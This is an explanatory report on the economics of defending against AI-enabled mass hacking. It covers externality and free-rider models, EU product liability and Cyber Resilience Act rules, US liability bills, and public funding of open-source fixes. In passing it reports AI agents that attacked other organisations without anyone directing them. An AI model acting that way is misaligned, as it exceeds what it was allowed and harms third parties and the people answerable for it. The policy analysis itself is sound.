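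Companies can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small group first. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers almost at once, so an hour's trial on 1 per cent of them might have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. A malicious update designed to do nothing for a week would pass that trial. A week-long trial would catch more of these updates, but it would also delay security fixes. Attackers began exploiting the React2Shell vulnerability within a day of its announcement, so waiting a week to release the fix widely would have left most users exposed to attacks for six more days.

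## Why is protection undersupplied, and who should pay for it?

Firms often turn down protections that would prevent more harm than they cost, because a firm bears only part of the loss from a break-in. Suppose a small firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $10,000 and cost its customers and suppliers another $40,000. A service that removed the risk would be worth $500 a year to all of them together but only $100 to the firm. If the service costs $200 a year, the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

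Economists call the other people's $40,000 loss an externality, a side effect that the person making a decision doesn't pay for. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compared insecure computers to air pollution for this reason. A consumer might pay $20 for antivirus software to protect their own files, but not to stop a virus from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for what a leak of card numbers or email addresses costs their customers. These companies tend to spend much more on security only after they are attacked themselves.

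Software buyers also can't easily tell which products are secure. Anderson and Moore explain this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. If buyers can't tell them apart, they won't pay more than the average of $1,500. The owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, a software maker that spends more on security can't charge more for it if customers can't check how secure the product is.

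The law would normally make the wrongdoer pay. But an operator with few resources could seldom compensate the victims, even if caught, so the victims bear the cost unless the law shifts it to a company that could have prevented the attack, or to taxpayers.

### Free riders and weakest links

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian showed that the reason for too little protection depends on how people's efforts combine. Sometimes security depends on total effort, as when many people test the same open-source program. In Varian's model, only the user with the most to gain relative to its costs then does any work.

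Suppose flaws in a program cost its largest user $30,000 a year and 10,000 small users $20 each. If finding and fixing the flaws costs $25,000 a year, the largest user will pay and everyone will benefit. If it costs $60,000, nobody will pay alone, even though the work would save the users a total of $230,000 a year. Each small user would be willing to give $10, but would get the same protection by letting the others pay.

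In other cases security depends on the least careful member of a group. If ten firms trust each other's logins, an intruder needs to get into only one of them. Extra care by the other nine achieves little, so in Varian's model they do no more than the firm with the least to gain. Such a group becomes less secure as it grows, because it is more likely to include a very careless member. Money for security does the most good at the least careful firm, which is also the least willing to spend its own.

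Varian also considered an attacker and a defender who each compare the cost of a unit of effort with what they would gain by winning. Suppose a unit costs the defender $10 with $10,000 at stake (a ratio of 0.1 per cent), and costs the attacker $50 with $2,000 to gain (2.5 per cent). The attacker's ratio is higher, so the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough protection to deter the attacker. If an AI agent cuts the attacker's unit cost to $1, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.05 per cent, below the defender's. The attacker then keeps trying, and the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. Real attackers differ, so the change would be more gradual, but the model shows how a modest security budget can stop being enough even if the defender changes nothing.

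### Two firms that depend on each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies how one firm's decision to protect itself depends on what others do. Its main example is airlines deciding whether to check bags for bombs when other airlines might transfer unchecked bags to them. The same model can describe two firms with access to each other's computers.

Suppose a break-in costs either firm $1 million. An unprotected firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of a direct break-in, and a 20 per cent chance of passing an intruder on to its neighbour. Protection costs $90,000 a year and stops direct break-ins, but not intruders who arrive through the neighbour. A second break-in in the same year does no further damage. The table shows one firm's average yearly cost.

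| | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| Firm does not | $100,000 | $280,000 |

Protection is worth $100,000 to the firm if its neighbour is also protected, but only $80,000 if the neighbour isn't, because an intruder may still get in through the neighbour. At a price of $90,000, the firm therefore gains $10,000 by protecting itself in the first case and loses $10,000 in the second. The two firms may both buy protection or both go without, and in either case neither gains by changing its decision alone. But when both go without, each firm's costs are $190,000 a year higher than when both are protected.

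More neighbours can make the problem worse. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, one infected machine can infect all the rest. Suppose the direct risk is still 10 per cent and each unprotected neighbour adds a 5 per cent risk. Protection is then worth $95,000 with one such neighbour, about $60,000 with ten and less than $8,000 with 50.

Mass attack can either strengthen or weaken the case for protection, depending on which risk it raises.

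| Situation | Direct risk | Risk from an unprotected neighbour | Value of protection if neighbour has it | Value if neighbour does not | What firms do at $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are rare | 2% | 4% | $20,000 | $19,200 | Neither protects itself |
| First example | 10% | 20% | $100,000 | $80,000 | Both or neither |
| Both risks double | 20% | 40% | $200,000 | $120,000 | Both protect themselves |
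| Only the neighbour risk rises | 10% | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | Both or neither |

When attacks are rare, going without protection is reasonable for both firms. Murphy and Stone think many trailing-edge organisations, which are slow to adopt fixes, made roughly this calculation while skilled attackers were scarce. Cheap agents make that calculation out of date. If direct attacks become common enough, firms will protect themselves without any new law. But agents that are good at moving between organisations, as the FBI says ARTEX is, mainly raise the risk of being attacked through a neighbour. A firm that can't trust its suppliers' security then has less reason to pay for its own.

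A small incentive can be enough to get firms to buy protection when they are waiting for each other. In the first example, a fine of slightly more than $10,000 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice whatever the neighbour did. A subsidy of the same size would also work, and only one firm would need it, because the other would then find protection worth buying at full price. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* points out that once everyone has protection, nobody gains by giving it up. A trade association could have the same effect by requiring its members to refuse connections from unprotected firms.

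If protection costs $150,000, neither firm will buy it even if the other does, although both would be better off if both did. The incentive to buy then has to be much larger. One option is to make each firm pay for the losses it passes on. Protection would then be worth up to $300,000 to a firm with a protected neighbour, because the firm would avoid those losses as well as its own. But Kunreuther and Heal warn that tracing a loss to its source can be slow and expensive. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators needed months to find out which bag had held the bomb. Tracing a stolen password through several sales could be just as hard.

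### Who could pay

Governments can place the cost of protection on several groups, and the evidence for doing so is uneven.

| Remedy | Who pays at first | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for software makers | Makers, and customers through higher prices | Bank liability for card fraud |
| Security rules for products | Makers, including small ones | Makers fix flaws faster when others disclose them |
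| Minimum standards for organisations | Every organisation covered | Some measures work, but it is less clear that requiring them does |
| Duties on model and hosting companies | Providers and their honest customers | Individual cases |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Warnings led some server owners to fix a flaw |

Anderson and Moore argue that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They compare American banks, which generally had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, with British banks, which could usually claim that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had become careless. The two countries' banks differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that spending alone does little if the people in charge don't suffer when security fails.

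If software makers had to pay for every loss, a customer could always recover the full cost of a break-in and would have little reason to replace a default password. Varian found that a negligence rule works better when security depends on the least careful party. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only someone who falls below it has to compensate the others.

### Europe's new liability law

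The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update, and a hacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the maker owes. Courts can reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, which leaves customers some reason to install fixes.

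But only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, so the firms that the Cairn operator's agents broke into would get nothing. Individuals can claim when an attacker destroys or corrupts data they don't use for work, but copying a file doesn't destroy or corrupt it. The directive therefore does little about the losses that attack agents most often cause. Businesses still have to rely on their contracts with software makers, which often limit how much the maker has to pay.

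Liability reform will also take effect slowly. The European Union began this reform in 2022, and the directive doesn't cover products already on the market. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will operate side by side for about ten years. Germany published its new law in October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Britain's Law Commission has proposed similar rules for software but won't publish its final report until late 2027. By contrast, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX four months after its release.

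### Rules for products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices before anyone suffers a loss. Its first major duty took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). National response teams receive these reports and pass them to other countries where the product is on sale. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that makers must also tell affected users.

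Such warnings should help against attacks that last for weeks, like those on the PHP flaws, but they come too late for an attack as fast as the one on ConnectWise's customers. Anderson and Moore cite research by Ashish Arora and colleagues, who found that public disclosure of flaws made software companies release fixes faster but increased attacks. The EU's reports go first to authorities, which may avoid some of those extra attacks but puts less public pressure on the maker to fix the flaw.

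The act's main security requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. They include safe default settings, which would help against many of the weaknesses that ARTEX agents used. But products already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them. If a shop bought an internet-connected security camera in 2025 and keeps it for ten years, the requirements may never apply to it. The reporting duty does cover older products, so the shop might at least hear that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

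Small developers may find these rules expensive. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026) notes that the act applies to companies of every size. If complying costs $20,000, a maker with a million customers pays 2 cents per customer, while one with 1,000 customers pays $20. Some small makers might leave the market, and their customers would move to a few large products, so a single flaw could affect more firms at once. The reporting system doesn't connect automatically to companies' software, so someone must fill in a web form, and a report sent to the wrong country's team may not count. At a two-person company, the person filling in the form may also have to write the fix.

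The law places a lighter burden on open-source developers. The liability directive excludes open-source software that people develop and supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for flaws in that software. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty will apply from December 2027 to open-source "stewards", organisations that support such software without selling it. Companies could respond by paying maintainers to improve the code they use, or they could send maintainers more security questionnaires, which would leave them less time to fix flaws. Governments could discourage the questionnaires by making the company that profits from the software responsible for checking it.

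### Standards for organisations

Governments can also require organisations to meet minimum standards, such as installing urgent fixes promptly. Kunreuther and Heal consider this justified when each firm is waiting for the others to protect themselves, even though every firm would avoid losses greater than what it spent if they all did.

Standards are especially good value for suppliers with access to many clients. Suppose an IT company serves 200 small firms and has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year. If a break-in would cost each client $10,000, the clients' combined expected loss is $40,000 a year. A $5,000 precaution that halves the risk would save them an expected $20,000 a year and cost $25 per client. A general standard for small firms would be much harder to justify, because few small firms could endanger so many others.

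An organisation can follow the rules and remain insecure. Before its 2017 breach, Equifax had a policy of installing critical fixes within 48 hours. Certificates can even mislead. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, probably because dubious companies had more reason to buy the seal. Inspectors would learn more by scanning an organisation's systems for unpatched flaws than by reading its policies.

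When thieves rob a firm, its customers, who had no say in its security, are victims too. Some people will still see fining the firm as blaming the victim. Regulators can avoid much of the unfairness by inspecting firms before a break-in and by not punishing those that met the standard. If regulators fine firms only after a reported break-in, firms will have a reason to hide break-ins, and other potential victims won't be warned.

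### Model and hosting companies in the United States

A company that rents out servers or AI models earns the same fee whether a customer is testing a system or stealing from it. Without a legal duty to check how customers use its service, it has little financial reason to do so. *The economics of cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) lists liability for such intermediaries as one way to correct this.

In early December 2026, the United States had no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act, and its politicians disagreed about whether to pass new rules for AI. In October, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could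 hack. It would also cover people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking.

The senators were responding mainly to agents that had attacked other organisations without anyone telling them to, and their bill would do less about mass misuse. Criminals who run ARTEX are already breaking the law, and American courts would struggle to enforce a judgment against the Chinese companies whose models most of them use. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts warn liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several people have modified an open model. The bill could still affect American companies that sell access to models. At least one large AI provider, however, has been shifting responsibility to business customers, with terms that make them "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's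 *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and the White House has relied on a voluntary pledge by AI companies that it calls "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

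Treating security as a shared problem has some support in both parties. In November, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds told the White House that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". In their letter, described in *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), they asked for faster development of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. They cited the PHP flaws, which had led government websites in Europe and elsewhere to go offline.

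### Public money

Public money suits work that benefits many people who can't easily agree on how to share the cost. Open-source maintenance is the clearest case. Maintainers had not yet patched about 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by early November. If each took two days to check and fix at $600 a day, clearing the backlog would cost about $5.3 million, or roughly 0.5% of the value of the AI access that OpenAI has promised to subsidise. The real cost could be several times higher, and new maintainers would need time to learn the code. But funding could let existing maintainers work full time on programs they now look after in their spare time.

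Securing hospitals and schools is another good use of public money. Fining a public hospital for poor security takes money from the care of patients, who may already have lost their records in a break-in. A grant to replace old equipment or pay for round-the-clock monitoring is more useful, as long as the hospital has to show that it spent the money on that.

Grants to ordinary small firms are harder to defend, because some of the money would pay for precautions the firms would have taken anyway. If a government gives 10,000 firms $500 each and 6,000 of them had already planned to improve their security, it spends $1,250 for each of the 4,000 that improve because of the grant. If break-ins at such a firm cost the firm and others a combined average of $500 a year, the grant is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts at least two and a half years. Paying a software maker $1 per firm to add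 automatic updates would usually be a better use of the money.
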